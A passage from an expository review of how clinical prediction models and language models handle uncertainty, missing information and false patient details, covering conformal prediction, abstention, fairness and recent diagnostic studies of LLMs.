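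Part of the spread in predictions comes from models that a careful developer would have rejected. With 10,000 training patients, the models' AUROCs ranged from 0.83 to 0.98, and some models fit the test patients so poorly that using them to decide on surgery would have been worse than using no model. The larger training sets also came from 100,000 artificial patients that the researchers generated from the real ones. A disease that affects 37% of patients allows wider ranges of predicted probability than a rare one. On the other hand, every model used the same six predictors, so the spread doesn't include differences caused by developers choosing different predictors.

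A model can improve results for patients as a group even if an equally useful model would have advised some of them differently, so Barreñada and colleagues don't conclude that doctors should abandon such models. They also argue that no patient has a single true risk, because each patient belongs to many groups, each with its own frequency of disease. The accident victim who can't name her medicines, for example, has a risk of 10% or 40%, depending on which group she is counted in.

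### Retraining the same model

Two models can disagree even if the developer makes the same choices for both. A neural network starts from random weights and processes the training records in random order, so training it twice on the same data gives two different networks. Miller and Blume (2026), in *Diagnostics for Individual-Level Prediction Instability in Machine Learning for Healthcare*, trained several types of model 100 times each to measure this disagreement. Their simulated patients had five predictors, only three of which carried any information.

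Researchers repeatedly fitted a logistic regression and a neural network with two hidden layers, each time to a new sample of 500 patients. The two models were almost equally accurate (73.4% and 73.0%), but for patients whose true risk was between 40% and 50%, the middle 95% of predictions spanned 26 percentage points for the regression and 49 for the network. With samples of 5,000 patients, the spans fell to 8 and 15 points. The comparison somewhat favours regression because the researchers generated the data with a logistic regression.

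They then kept the same 500 patients and changed only the random starting point. The regression gave identical predictions every time because its fitting method involves no randomness. The network's predictions still spanned 14 points, a considerable difference to result from a random number. Miller and Blume call this "comparable in magnitude" to the effect of drawing new patients, but in this case it is less than a third as large. Developers can reduce the spread by averaging the predictions of many retrained networks.

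A wide spread in predictions matters most near a treatment threshold. Miller and Blume define a patient's flip rate as the proportion of pairs of retrained models that put the patient on opposite sides of the threshold. If 90 of 100 models recommend treatment and 10 do not, 900 of the 4,950 pairs disagree, so the flip rate is 18%. In data on deaths within 30 days of a heart attack, where the threshold was about 7%, the predictions varied most for high-risk patients. For such a patient, a prediction of 45% instead of 30% would not change the treatment decision, although it might well change what the doctor tells the family.

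### Intervals and sets of probabilities

The simplest way to show uncertainty in a patient's probability is to put an interval around it, but a standard confidence interval covers only the uncertainty from a limited sample. In the ovarian cancer study, a model trained on 10,000 patients could have shown an interval about 4 percentage points wide, while reasonable alternatives to that model would have given the same woman very different probabilities.

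A related measure is the effective sample size, the number of similar patients whose outcomes would give an equally precise estimate. If a patient's estimated risk is 20% and the effective sample size is 10, the estimate is about as precise as one based on finding two cases among ten similar patients. Barreñada and colleagues suggest that a model might decline to give a probability when the effective sample size is below 10. They acknowledge that this addresses only uncertainty from the sample.

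Another approach replaces the single probability with the set of all probabilities that the data allow. In the accident example, 60 patients with a brain injury and 90 without one can't report their medicines. Multiple imputation assumes that they resemble other patients with the same diagnosis, while a set-based method considers every possibility. If none of these 60 injured patients take anticoagulants and all 90 uninjured ones do, the values-only risk for people who take the drugs is 8/179, or 4.5%. In the opposite case, it is 68/149, or 46%. For people who don't take the drugs, the range is 3.8% to 11%.

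These ranges can be enough for a decision. Suppose the hospital scans anyone whose risk is above 15%. People who don't take anticoagulants fall below that level whatever the silent patients take. For people who do take them, the decision depends on an assumption that the data can't confirm, and reporting only a single figure of 18% would hide this.

In 2003 Marco Zaffalon and his colleagues used such a method, the naive credal classifier, to diagnose dementia from incomplete results on computerised cognitive tests. The classifier assumes that findings are conditionally independent, like the early "idiot Bayes" programs, but it works with a set of probabilities instead of one figure for each finding. It rules out a diagnosis only if some other diagnosis is more probable under every member of the set, so it lists several diagnoses when the data are not good enough to leave just one.

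Sets can also show what a missing finding might change. In the Bayes example, a doctor who sees a range of 2.7% to 31% instead of a single figure of 10% can tell that it is worth asking about the symptom. But the method gives the worst case as much weight as the most likely one. When many findings are missing, the range may run from almost 0% to almost 100%, which does not help the doctor.

### Conformal prediction

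Conformal prediction gives each patient a list of possible diagnoses and guarantees how often such lists contain the right one, for example at least 90% of the time.

1. The developers train a model, then take a separate group of patients whose diagnoses they know. Suppose there are 99 of these calibration patients.
2. For each calibration patient, they calculate a score, such as 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the correct diagnosis. If the model gave it 70%, the score is 0.30. If the model gave it only 5%, the score is 0.95.
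3. They sort the scores and take the 90th smallest as the cut-off. With *n* patients and a permitted error rate of α, the cut-off is the score at position (*n* + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.
4. For a new patient, the program lists every diagnosis whose score is no higher than the cut-off.

If the cut-off is 0.85, the list contains every diagnosis with a probability of at least 15%. For a patient with chest pain, the model might give 55% to a strained muscle, 30% to acid reflux, 10% to a heart attack and 5% to a clot in the lung. The list would contain strained muscle and acid reflux.

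If the new patient comes from the same population as the 99 others, her score is equally likely to have any of the 100 ranks. It is therefore among the lowest 90 at least 90% of the time, and whenever it is, the list includes her true diagnosis. This guarantee holds however poor the model is, because a poor model has a higher cut-off and produces longer lists.

But the guarantee has three limits. It treats all mistakes alike, so the list for chest pain can leave out a heart attack that has a 10% probability. It no longer holds if the new patients differ from the calibration patients, for example because the hospital has changed its scanner. And it applies to all lists together, so the short ones that doctors will find most convincing can be right less often. For example, if 90% of all lists are right, but half of the lists contain both "diseased" and "healthy" and are therefore always right,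 then only 80% of the lists with a single answer are right.

### Patients with missing values

A guarantee that holds only on average can also hide poor results for patients who lack a particular value. Suppose the accident hospital uses the complete-case model, enters "no" for anyone who can't report their medicines, and wants lists that are right for at least 85% of patients. The model gives every patient a brain injury risk of either 9.0% or 4.2%. Uninjured patients therefore have scores of 0.09 or less, and injured patients have scores above 0.9. Since 90% of patients are uninjured, the cut-off is 0.09 and every list contains only "no brain injury".

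These lists are right for 90% of patients, which exceeds the target. They are right for 95% of the patients who could answer, but for only 60% of those who couldn't.

*Conformal Prediction with Missing Values* (Zaffran, Dieuleveut and colleagues, 2023) proves that the average guarantee holds for almost any method of filling in missing values, whatever the reason they are missing. It also shows that the results tend to fall short of the target for some patterns of missing values. *Fair Conformal Prediction for Incomplete Covariate Data* (2025) reaches the same conclusion. Both papers therefore look for a guarantee that holds separately for each pattern.

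The obvious solution is to set a separate cut-off for each pattern. Among the 150 silent accident victims, the 60 with a brain injury have a score of 0.96, so the cut-off rises to 0.96 and the lists for all 150 contain both "brain injury" and "no brain injury". The doctor can then see that neither has been ruled out.

By the formula in step 3, this needs at least nine calibration patients with each pattern for a 90% guarantee. With fewer, the program has to list every diagnosis. Hong and colleagues' laboratory records had only about eight patients per pattern on average.

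Zaffran and colleagues address the shortage by hiding values in the calibration patients' records to match the gaps in the new patient's record. A patient with complete data can then stand in for one whose lactate is missing. The method works only when the gaps carry no further information about the diagnosis. Hiding an alert patient's list of medicines does not make her resemble an unconscious one, so if the hospital used the method in the accident example, the lists for silent patients would still read "no brain injury".

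Two later methods are meant to handle any kind of missing data. In *Mask-Conditional Conformal Prediction*, Fan, Park and colleagues (2025) fill in the calibration data by multiple imputation, hide the values that the new patient lacks, and then reweight the calibration patients to correct for their remaining differences from the new patient. Their intervals were considerably narrower than those of earlier methods that offer a guarantee for each pattern of missing values. *Beyond Imputation* (2026) proves a weaker guarantee. For any one predictor, the results meet the target among all patients who lack it, but not necessarily among patients who lack a particular combination of predictors.

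A guarantee for each predictor would expose the failure in the accident example, where only one value can be missing. But it might not reveal a failure in a small group missing several values, such as unconscious patients who also have no oxygen reading. Most of this work concerns intervals around a predicted quantity, so hospitals would need to see it tested on diagnoses.

### Declining to answer

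A model can also decline to diagnose when its confidence is too low. *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* traces the formal study of this option to work by Chow in 1970. The main idea is to weigh the harm of a mistake against the drawbacks of referring the patient to someone else.

For example, suppose that missing a disease does 20 times as much harm as an unnecessary referral, and diagnosing it wrongly does 5 times as much. If a patient's probability of disease is *p*, the expected harm is 20*p* for clearing the patient, 5(1 − *p*) for diagnosing the disease and 1 for referral. The model should therefore clear patients below 5%, diagnose those above 80% and refer everyone in between. In the Bayes example, it would clear patients without the symptom (2.7%) and refer those with the symptom (31%) or with no information about it (10%).

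Some systems use a simpler rule that ignores these consequences. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) describes a system that hides a prediction when its entropy reaches a set level. Entropy is a measure of uncertainty that, for two possible outcomes, is highest at 50% and falls to zero at 0 and 100%. A 10% risk of disease has the same entropy as a 90% risk, so the rule treats them as equally certain. But a 10% risk of a heart attack is far too high for a model to clear the patient.

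Neither rule detects a false finding. If a patient denies a symptom he has, the model would clear him with high confidence when it should refer him. A threshold on a language model's stated confidence has the same weakness, and that confidence may be wrong for other reasons too.

In a 2026 telemedicine study, Saenz and colleagues compared an AI system's diagnoses with those of clinicians. The diagnoses matched in 96.3% of cases above the system's confidence threshold and 87.0% of cases below it. Disagreement was about three and a half times as common below the threshold (13.0% against 3.7%), so the system's confidence helped predict whether clinicians would agree with it.

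The usefulness of such a threshold depends on how many cases fall below it. If one case in five did, then among 1,000 patients, the 200 below the threshold would include 26 disagreements and the 800 above it would include about 30. If the system declined to diagnose those 200, agreement would rise from 94.4% across all patients to 96.3% among the rest. The system would also withhold 174 diagnoses that the clinicians would have shared, and more than half of the disagreements would remain.

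*AI-Assisted Clinical Decision Support Versus Standard Teleconsultation in Adult Medicine* notes that a comparison with clinicians who could see the AI's output measures agreement and does not give an unbiased estimate of accuracy. Finding out how many of the 96.3% were right would require an independent diagnosis, preferably with some follow-up.

Tel Aviv University's *Can AI Help Doctors Make Better Diagnoses?* describes a system in a virtual urgent care clinic that makes no recommendation in about one case in five because its confidence is too low. UCSF's *AI shows promise in improving diagnostic and management quality* reports that the system's recommendations matched the physician's in only 56.8% of the visits where it was confident. That figure depends heavily on the definition of agreement, which covered treatment as well as diagnosis and counted some reasonable alternatives as disagreements.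 The AI's developer funded the study. The comparison doesn't show how the system would have done in the cases where it made no recommendation.

### What abstention costs

The most visible drawback of declining to diagnose is delay, which patients in the Thai eye clinics faced when their photographs were rejected. A hospital also needs enough specialists to see the patients a model refers, who tend to be the difficult cases that take longest.

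*Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) tested clinicians with a system that could withhold its prediction. Withholding reduced the harm from automation bias, the tendency to follow a computer's advice even when it is wrong. But it also led clinicians to miss more diagnoses, possibly because they took a withheld prediction to mean that the patient did not have the disease.

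This mistake is easier to make when a system assesses several diseases at once. If the screen shows a result for pneumonia and nothing for heart failure, a doctor may assume the system has ruled out heart failure. In the study, withheld predictions negatively influenced clinicians who had not used AI before, but not those who had. Some participants may not have understood how the system worked, so better training might reduce the effect. A message such as "heart failure: not assessed" might also help, although the study did not test one.

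Referral is not always the right response to a model's uncertainty. *Decide, Ask, or Defer* (2026) criticises earlier research for not distinguishing between the things that can happen after a model abstains. A patient with an ambiguous scan may need a specialist, but if nobody has asked the patient about a symptom, the next step is to ask.

### Who is left without a diagnosis

Abstention affects some patients more than others. A model usually has less data on small groups, so its predictions for them tend to be less certain and to fall below the threshold more often. Patients with incomplete records face a similar problem. If a model declined to assess anyone whose records fell short of Lee and colleagues' standard for research, it would refuse 83% of the Hispanic patients and 72% of the Black patients in their Florida network.

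*Unequal Uncertainty* cites evidence that, among patients who do get an answer, abstention can widen differences in accuracy between groups and may even lower accuracy for the group that already had the worst results. This happens when the model is confidently wrong about that group. Suppose the model is confident about 60 of 100 patients in the group and right about 42 of them, and unsure about the other 40 but right about 32. Its accuracy is 74% if it answers for everyone and 70% if it answers only when confident.

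Abstention can also make a model fairer. *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (2026) cites a result by Schreuder and Chzhen that a model that has to give an answer for everyone can't always meet certain standards of fairness, such as equal error rates in every group. Other researchers have designed models that abstain about equally often in each group, so that no group is excluded far more than another. Such a model would have to answer in some cases where it was less sure.

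*Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* proposes a different rule, which does not depend on the model's confidence. For each group of similar patients, a statistical test checks whether the data are consistent with giving everyone in the group the same answer, either "yes" or "no". The model abstains only if the data rule out both answers. Small groups rarely provide enough data to rule out either answer, so the rule does not exclude them merely for being small. This could be dangerous in medicine. If a hospital has seen only five patients like the one in front of the doctor, the rule would probably let the model answer, even though the shortage of similar patients is itself a good reason to refer her.

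## Language models given incomplete or false histories

A model with a fixed list of predictors has a field for each finding, so a program can detect when one is empty. An LLM reads free text, which has no such fields. If nobody asked a patient how suddenly her headache began, the text doesn't mention it.

### Facts that the text does not mention

An LLM splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It computes a probability for every possible next token based on all the tokens so far, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. It produces a diagnosis in this way. Reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 write long working before they answer, which may list facts that nobody has established yet, but nothing in the process requires such a list.

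When nobody has asked a question, a Bayesian network always averages over the possible answers. An LLM is not guaranteed to do this, but it can use anything a patient mentions, whereas a network can use only the findings its builders included.

*Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (Sivanathan, Nageswaran and colleagues, 2026) attributes LLMs' errors to how they are trained. Developers first train a model to continue text in the most probable way, then adjust it to give answers that people prefer. The paper argues that neither stage teaches the model to notice what information is absent, or to recognise that missing a dangerous disease does far more harm than ordering an unnecessary scan.

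The texts may add to the problem, because people who write up medical cases usually mention what matters. Suppose that, in the Bayes example, they mention the symptom for 95% of the patients who have it and note its absence for half of those who don't, and that these rates are the same with and without the disease. The symptom would then not be mentioned at all in 383 of 1,000 write-ups, and 14 of those 383 patients would have the disease. An LLM that learned from these cases would be right to lower the probability from 10% to 3.7% when a similar write-up leaves the symptom out. But if the text comes from a patient who wasn't asked about the symptom and wouldn't have brought it up even if they had it, the correct probability is still 10%. This is another form of missingness shift. The numbers are invented, and it is unclear how much the effect contributes to real errors.

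### Headache histories with most of the facts removed

In *Medical errors in large language models revealed using 1,000 synthetic clinical transcripts*, Auger and Scott (2026) tested the effect of shortening patients' histories. They simulated 1,000 consultations about headache or facial pain, giving each patient one of 33 diagnoses and a matching set of 40 clinical features. A small language model, GPT-OSS 20B, played the patients, who varied in talkativeness, English proficiency and health knowledge. The simulated doctor asked about all 40 features in some consultations and as few as 8 in others.

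Two OpenAI models, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5-mini, read every transcript, listed the possible diagnoses and answered six further questions about tests, drugs and follow-up. They could recommend each test, advise against it or reply that it was "inappropriate to decide".

With complete histories, GPT-5.2 listed the correct diagnosis in 97.5% of cases and GPT-5-mini in 84.9%. With a fifth of the information, both models still listed migraine and tension-type headache in every patient who had them. But they listed subarachnoid haemorrhage (bleeding around the brain), meningitis and acute glaucoma in no more than half of the patients who had them.

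| Response | GPT-5.2, full history | GPT-5.2, 20% of history | GPT-5-mini, full history | GPT-5-mini, 20% of history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of diagnoses listed | 5.28 | 5.27 | 5.42 | 5.26 |
| "Inappropriate to decide" about a test | 5.2% | 13.8% | 3.5% | 7.2% |
| Emergencies sent to routine follow-up or self-care | 7.0% | 42.9% | 9.3% | 54.8% |

Neither model listed more diagnoses when given less history, although a doctor who knows less should usually consider more. The models rarely declined to decide about a test, even with four-fifths of the history missing. The last row is the most worrying because these patients had conditions that could kill or blind them, and routine follow-up meant an appointment in one to six months. Across all emergencies, GPT-5.2 gave this unsafe advice to 23.5% of women and 7.3% of men.

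The models sometimes gave advice that didn't fit their own list of diagnoses. A lumbar puncture, in which a doctor takes fluid from the lower back, can reveal a subarachnoid haemorrhage and is typically appropriate between 12 hours and 14 days after the bleed. When the transcript contained 40% of the information or less, both models advised against a lumbar puncture for every patient in that window, even when they had listed a haemorrhage as a possibility. The figures for all patients in the window (12.5% for GPT-5.2 and 18.8% for GPT-5-mini) match 2 and 3 patients out of 16, so this finding probably covers only a handful of patients.

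Missing information doesn't explain all the failures. Both models were good at recognising idiopathic intracranial hypertension, a build-up of pressure around the brain that can damage sight. But they never recommended a lumbar puncture for patients with symptoms of raised pressure, for whom it is both a test and a treatment. The stronger model, GPT-5.2, also avoided some of GPT-5-mini's mistakes. With 40% of the information or less, GPT-5-mini recommended indomethacin for a third of the patients with a brain haemorrhage, for whom the drug is potentially dangerous, while GPT-5.2 recommended it for none of them.

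The test was harsh in that each diagnosis accounted for about 3% of the simulated patients. Among real people with headaches, migraine is common and subarachnoid haemorrhage is rare, so a model that uses realistic frequencies will pick migraine when it has few facts, and will usually be right. Sending the patient home is still a mistake, because a missed brain haemorrhage is so harmful that even a small risk of one justifies a referral.

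It is also unclear how often the models should have declined to decide. Eight facts are sometimes enough to justify a scan, and ordering one may be safer than waiting for another fact. Auger and Scott argue that doctors become more cautious when they know less, but they report no results from doctors given the same transcripts. The experiment therefore shows that the models' advice became more dangerous as histories got shorter, but not how much worse it was than a doctor's would have been.

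### Questions that cannot be answered

Exam questions offer a simpler test of whether a model can detect that it has too little information. In *When Confidence Fails*, Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues (2026) took 500 multiple-choice questions from Indian medical entrance exams and replaced the correct option in each with "Insufficient information to determine the correct answer". GPT-4o chose this option for 38.2% of the questions, GPT-4o-mini for 36.8%, Mistral-7B for 23.8%, GPT-5 for 19.2% and Llama-3-8B for 15.6%.

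GPT-5 was among the models least likely to abstain, but it was less confident in its wrong answers. It gave a wrong answer with a stated confidence of at least 80% on 18.6% of the questions, compared with 42.8% for GPT-4o. Its average confidence fell from 81% on the original questions to 69% after the researchers deleted the correct options.

The experiment is only weak evidence about missing clinical facts, because the researchers removed the correct answer from the options, not information about the patient. Someone who recognizes appendicitis but can't find it among the options has enough information, so "none of the above" would be a better reply than "insufficient information".

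Tahermazandarani and colleagues also added warnings to the original questions, such as a note that some clinical details might be incomplete. The models' confidence hardly changed. It had little reason to fall, because the questions were as complete as before and the models answered them about equally well, but the researchers treat the lack of change as a failure. A more serious fault was that most of the models were overconfident even without the warnings. GPT-4o was right 78% of the time but stated an average confidence of 91%. GPT-5 was an exception, as it was right 83% of the time and stated an average confidence of 81%.

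The MetaMedQA question set separates the two problems by including some questions whose correct option is missing and others that nobody could answer. Griot, Hemptinne and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models lack essential metacognition for reliable medical reasoning*, used MetaMedQA to test twelve models and found that they had trouble recognising when a question lacked the information needed to answer it. According to Sivanathan and colleagues, almost none of the models could recognise this.

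Newer models do better. *Medical LLM Metacognition Is Multidimensional* (2026) tested GPT-5.5 and GPT-4.1-nano, a much smaller and older model, on the 1,373 questions.

| Measure | GPT-4.1-nano | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 56.4% | 84.9% |
| Average stated confidence | 79.7% | 91.2% |
| Missing correct option recognised | 19.1% | 67.8% |
| Unanswerable question recognised | 25.9% | 56.2% |

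GPT-5.5 still failed to recognise 44% of the unanswerable questions, and its average confidence in its wrong answers was high. The retest dates from May 2026, and none of the studies described here tested a model released in the second half of that year. "Almost none" no longer describes what LLMs can do, but recognising a defective exam question is easier than noticing which of 40 facts a patient has left out, because the exam question comes with an explicit option to reject it, while a patient's story may seem complete.

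### Members of the public using chatbots

The researchers in the headache study chose which facts to leave out, but people who consult a chatbot themselves decide what to type. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 British adults descriptions of medical problems and asked them to imagine having those problems at home. Three doctors wrote the ten scenarios, including one about a student with a sudden, severe headache. Participants had to name the conditions they thought relevant and choose what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance.

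Some participants used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. A control group used their usual methods, mostly internet searches or their own knowledge. The researchers also gave each full scenario directly to the models. The table shows how often at least one relevant condition appeared at each stage.

| Model | Model given the full scenario | Model talking to a participant | Participant's final answer |
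|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | below 34.5% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | below 34.5% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | below 34.5% |

The average fell from 94.9% to about 69% when participants described the problem in their own words, and to less than 34.5% in the participants' final answers. More of the loss therefore came after a model had mentioned a relevant condition than before.

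Part of the first drop came from information that participants left out. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely. In 16 of them, the participant's first message gave only part of the necessary information. Participants added symptoms later in only seven of these 16, sometimes because the model asked. One participant seems to have withheld facts to test the model's suggestions against them.

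Patients often don't know which symptoms matter, so it would be unfair to blame only the participants for these gaps. A model that gives advice after an incomplete first message has also failed to obtain the missing information. The models also made mistakes with the information they were given. Two participants described a subarachnoid haemorrhage in very similar words, but the model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

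The second drop came from a failure to communicate the answer. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Participants' final answers contained an average of 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7% were correct, so participants were hardly better than chance at picking out the correct suggestions. A model may suggest the right diagnosis and still not help if, for example, it lists meningitis alongside two harmless explanations without making clear which one needs urgent attention.

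Participants with a chatbot chose the right course of action about as often as the control group, but the control group had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition. The participants weren't ill, however, and someone with a real headache would know more about it than a written scenario contains and have more reason to pay attention to the advice. The three models date from 2024, and newer ones may ask better questions. Greater medical knowledge alone would not have helped much, since these models already identified a relevant condition in almost every case when they had the full text.

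Bean and colleagues also replaced the participants with LLMs playing the same role. These simulated users named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time and had difficulty with different scenarios than real people did. This is a reason to be cautious about the simulated patients in the headache study, although their role was easier to imitate because they only had to answer a doctor's questions.

### Irrelevant and false details

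Irrelevant facts in a history can also cause errors. An irrelevant fact has a likelihood ratio of 1, so it should leave the probability in the Bayes example at 10%. If a model instead treats three irrelevant facts as weak evidence for the disease, each with a ratio of 1.5, the probability rises to 27%.

McCoy and colleagues tested this kind of judgement in 2025 by giving models new information about a case and asking how it changed their assessment. Sivanathan and colleagues report that leading models did worse than senior doctors and were overconfident. Hippo Education's *Teaching AI to Think Like a Clinician* quotes a passage saying that reasoning models "underused the 0 response", the option for a fact that changes nothing. The headache study found the opposite fault, in that the loss of important facts changed the output too little.

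Omar and colleagues (2025) tested language models on case descriptions containing an invented laboratory result, physical sign or disease. Monnerat reports in *Can AI Say “I Don’t Know” in Clinical Medicine?* that there were 300 cases and that the models accepted the false detail 50% to 82% of the time. According to Sivanathan and colleagues, the models often also built clinical explanations around it.

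Some of these details referred to things that don't exist, so a model with enough medical knowledge could have flagged them. Medical knowledge alone doesn't reveal that a patient has falsely denied a symptom, and a doctor could easily believe the denial too. The 50% to 82% range therefore measures how often models accept a questionable statement, not how often patients' mistakes lead to a wrong diagnosis.

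MedMisBench, a set of 10,932 test items published in 2026, comes closer to measuring the effect on answers. Sivanathan and colleagues report that the models' average accuracy fell from 71.1% on the original questions to 38.0% after the researchers added a plausible falsehood. The models were most likely to accept a falsehood written in the authoritative style of a medical document, and less likely to accept one presented as opinion. An error that a doctor has copied into a patient's file may therefore do more damage than the same error in the patient's own words.

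The size of the drop in accuracy depends on how the researchers chose the falsehoods. A statement designed to point to a particular wrong answer will do more harm than a typical slip of memory, which may concern something unimportant. If a false test result would indicate another disease, changing the diagnosis is the correct response to the text, even though it is wrong for the patient. An LLM may have an advantage over a model with a fixed list of predictors because it can read an old letter in the file that contradicts what the patient said, though it has to notice the conflict.

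Patients also offer their own explanations, such as "it's probably just stress". Ibrahim and colleagues, cited by Sivanathan and colleagues, found that training models to be warmer made them more likely to make errors and to agree with a user's mistaken belief, especially when the user was upset. A patient who plays down her symptoms out of fear may most need a model to disagree with her.

These failures vary between products. In *OpenEvidence errs on the safe side in a structured test*, Jia, Omar and colleagues (2026) cite an earlier test in which ChatGPT Health, a service for the public, recommended care that was not urgent enough in 51.6% of true emergencies and could be swayed by other people's opinions. They tested OpenEvidence, a service for doctors, and found that its errors tended toward caution. Too much caution is also a problem, because it fills emergency departments with people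 who don't need to be there.

### Real emergency patients

The strongest evidence that an LLM can cope with limited information comes from an emergency department in Boston. Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (*Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, *Science*, 2026) compared OpenAI's o1 with two senior hospital doctors on the records of 76 real patients. At three stages of each patient's visit, the model and the doctors read the same text and listed up to five possible diagnoses. Two other doctors graded the lists without knowing whether the model or a doctor had written them, and could rarely guess. The table shows how often a list included the correct diagnosis or something very close to it.

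| Stage | o1 | Doctor 1 | Doctor 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage on arrival | 67.1% | 55.3% | 50.0% |
| After seeing an emergency doctor | 72.4% | 61.8% | 52.6% |
| Admission to a ward or intensive care | 81.6% | 78.9% | 69.7% |

The model did better than both doctors at every stage. Its lead was largest at triage, when the least information was available. At that stage, it was right for 51 patients, compared with 42 and 38 for the doctors. Some of the differences at the first two stages were statistically significant. All three improved with more information, so missing information did affect the model, but it affected the doctors at least as much.

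Brodeur and colleagues also tested o1-preview, an early version of the same model, on written cases. It scored a median of 89% on questions about managing patients, compared with 34% for doctors using their usual resources and 41% for doctors using GPT-4. On 136 difficult published cases, it chose the correct next test 87.5% of the time. The researchers then asked it to estimate probabilities before and after a test result, and compared its answers with those of 553 clinicians. The clinicians' estimates varied much more, and the model's estimates for heart disease after a test were considerably more accurate. This is some evidence against the idea that LLMs are generally bad at revising a judgement.

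Many medical tests of AI use tidy cases written for teaching. The study reported in Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026) used unedited emergency records, so its result is hard to dismiss as skill at exam questions. Adam Rodman, one of the study's senior authors, emphasises that the model worked with the messy data of a real emergency department.

However, clinicians had written those records. The study's preprint, *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (2024), reports that a triage nurse had recorded the patient's age, sex, main complaint, vital signs and urgency, along with a note and a presumptive diagnosis, and that the later records included the emergency doctor's own reasoning. A professional had already questioned the patient and worked out which remarks mattered, so the model did not have to.

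This helps explain why the Boston and headache results differ so much. A nurse with room for only a few facts will try to record the important ones. In the headache study, if each of the 40 features was equally likely to be kept, a history cut to 20% would omit any one decisive fact, such as the sudden onset of pain, four times out of five. The studies also measured different things. In the Boston study, a list of five diagnoses counted as a success if one of them was right, but in the headache study GPT-5.2 could list a haemorrhage and still advise against the test for it.

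Brodeur and colleagues found a similar weakness themselves. Using the triage information from 18 teaching cases, they measured the share of diagnoses too dangerous to miss that appeared on each list of possible diagnoses. The median for o1-preview was 92%, which was not significantly higher than for GPT-4 or the doctors, so the model's advantage in finding the correct diagnosis doesn't necessarily extend to listing the dangerous ones.

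According to the preprint, the researchers selected only patients whom the hospital later admitted to a medical ward or intensive care. The study therefore can't show how often the model would have raised a false alarm about a minor problem or wrongly reassured someone whom the hospital had sent home. The doctors were specialists in internal medicine, not emergency medicine, and like the model they had only the text, although in practice they could have examined the patient. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model*, Gustavo Carneiro, a professor of AI at the University of Surrey, notes that the task was to give a second opinion, not to make decisions in real time.

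Rao and colleagues reached a much less favourable conclusion about early diagnosis in *JAMA Network Open* the same month. They tested 21 models, including versions of ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok, and Science Media Centre Spain's *AI models are still not reliable for unsupervised medical diagnosis* reports that the models' reasoning was still limited at the initial stage. Reasoning models did only slightly better than earlier ones, according to epocrates.

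Differences in marking may account for some of the disagreement. According to 2 Minute Medicine's *Large language models (LLMs) performed poorly in navigating early clinical diagnostic uncertainty*, Rao and colleagues used teaching cases with questions that required the models to select every correct option, and medical students marked the answers against a key. A model that put the right disease first but left out two reasonable alternatives could do badly under this marking and still get full marks in the Boston study. For a patient with chest pain, one of the missing alternatives might be a heart attack, which a doctor has to rule out before sending the patient home.

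## Asking for the missing information

A diagnostic model that lacks a fact can ask for it. It has to choose which questions to ask and which tests to request, and decide when it has enough information to stop. Researchers have built programs that do this since at least 1968, when Gorry and Barnett published one for kidney disease. Nori, Daswani and colleagues write in *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025) that such programs could reach expert level but never spread widely, because their builders had to collect detailed probabilities linking findings to diseases. An LLM can propose a question about anything without that data, but its probabilities are less dependable.

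### Expected information gain

One way to choose a question is to estimate how much uncertainty the answer will remove. Entropy measures that uncertainty. For a disease with probability *p*, it is

H(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*).

Entropy is measured in bits, and one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. In the Bayes example, the 10% prior has an entropy of 0.469 bits.

The program doesn't know the answer in advance, so it calculates the entropy that would remain after each possible answer and averages these values, weighted by how likely each answer is. The expected information gain is the starting entropy minus this average. The table shows this calculation for the symptom in the Bayes example, first with truthful answers and then with the misreporting rates used earlier (70% of patients with the symptom report it, and so do 5% of those without it).

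| Answer | Chance of this answer | Probability of disease | Remaining entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truthful "yes" | 26% | 31% | 0.890 bits |
| Truthful "no" | 74% | 2.7% | 0.179 bits |
| Unreliable "yes" | 22% | 26% | 0.827 bits |
| Unreliable "no" | 78% | 5.5% | 0.308 bits |

If patients answer truthfully, the average remaining entropy is 0.364 bits, so the question reduces entropy by 0.105 bits. If their answers are unreliable, the average is 0.421 bits and the reduction is 0.048 bits, less than half as much. A blood test that reduces entropy by 0.07 bits should therefore come after the question if patients are truthful and before it if they misreport. A program that takes unreliable answers at face value will put the two in the wrong order.

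A "yes" raises the probability from 10% to 31%, which nearly doubles the entropy because 31% is closer to an even chance. The diagnosis is then less certain than before, although the answer provided important information. Only the average entropy over all possible answers is guaranteed not to rise.

### Cost and harm

Bits measure uncertainty but do not measure the consequences of a decision. Under the earlier rule for declining to diagnose, a referral counts as 1 unit of harm and a missed disease as 20, so the hospital clears anyone whose risk is below 5%. If nobody asks about the symptom, every patient has a 10% risk and the hospital refers all 1,000, for a total of 1,000 units. If it asks and patients answer truthfully, it refers the 260 who say "yes" and clears the 740 who say "no", missing 20 cases. The total falls to 660 units, with 260 from referrals and 400 from missed cases.

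After accounting for the misreporting rates, the risk after a "no" is 5.5%, which is slightly too high to clear anyone. The hospital therefore refers every patient whatever they answer, so the question doesn't help it decide, although the answer still provides 0.048 bits of information.

Information gain can also favour the wrong question. Suppose a model gives a patient with a headache a 50% probability of migraine, 49% of tension-type headache and 1% of bleeding around the brain. A question that perfectly separates migraine from the other two provides 1 bit of information, while one that perfectly identifies the bleed provides only 0.08. Yet missing the bleed can kill the patient, while confusing the two common headaches does little harm. A test's price, risks, discomfort and waiting time also matter.

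### One question at a time

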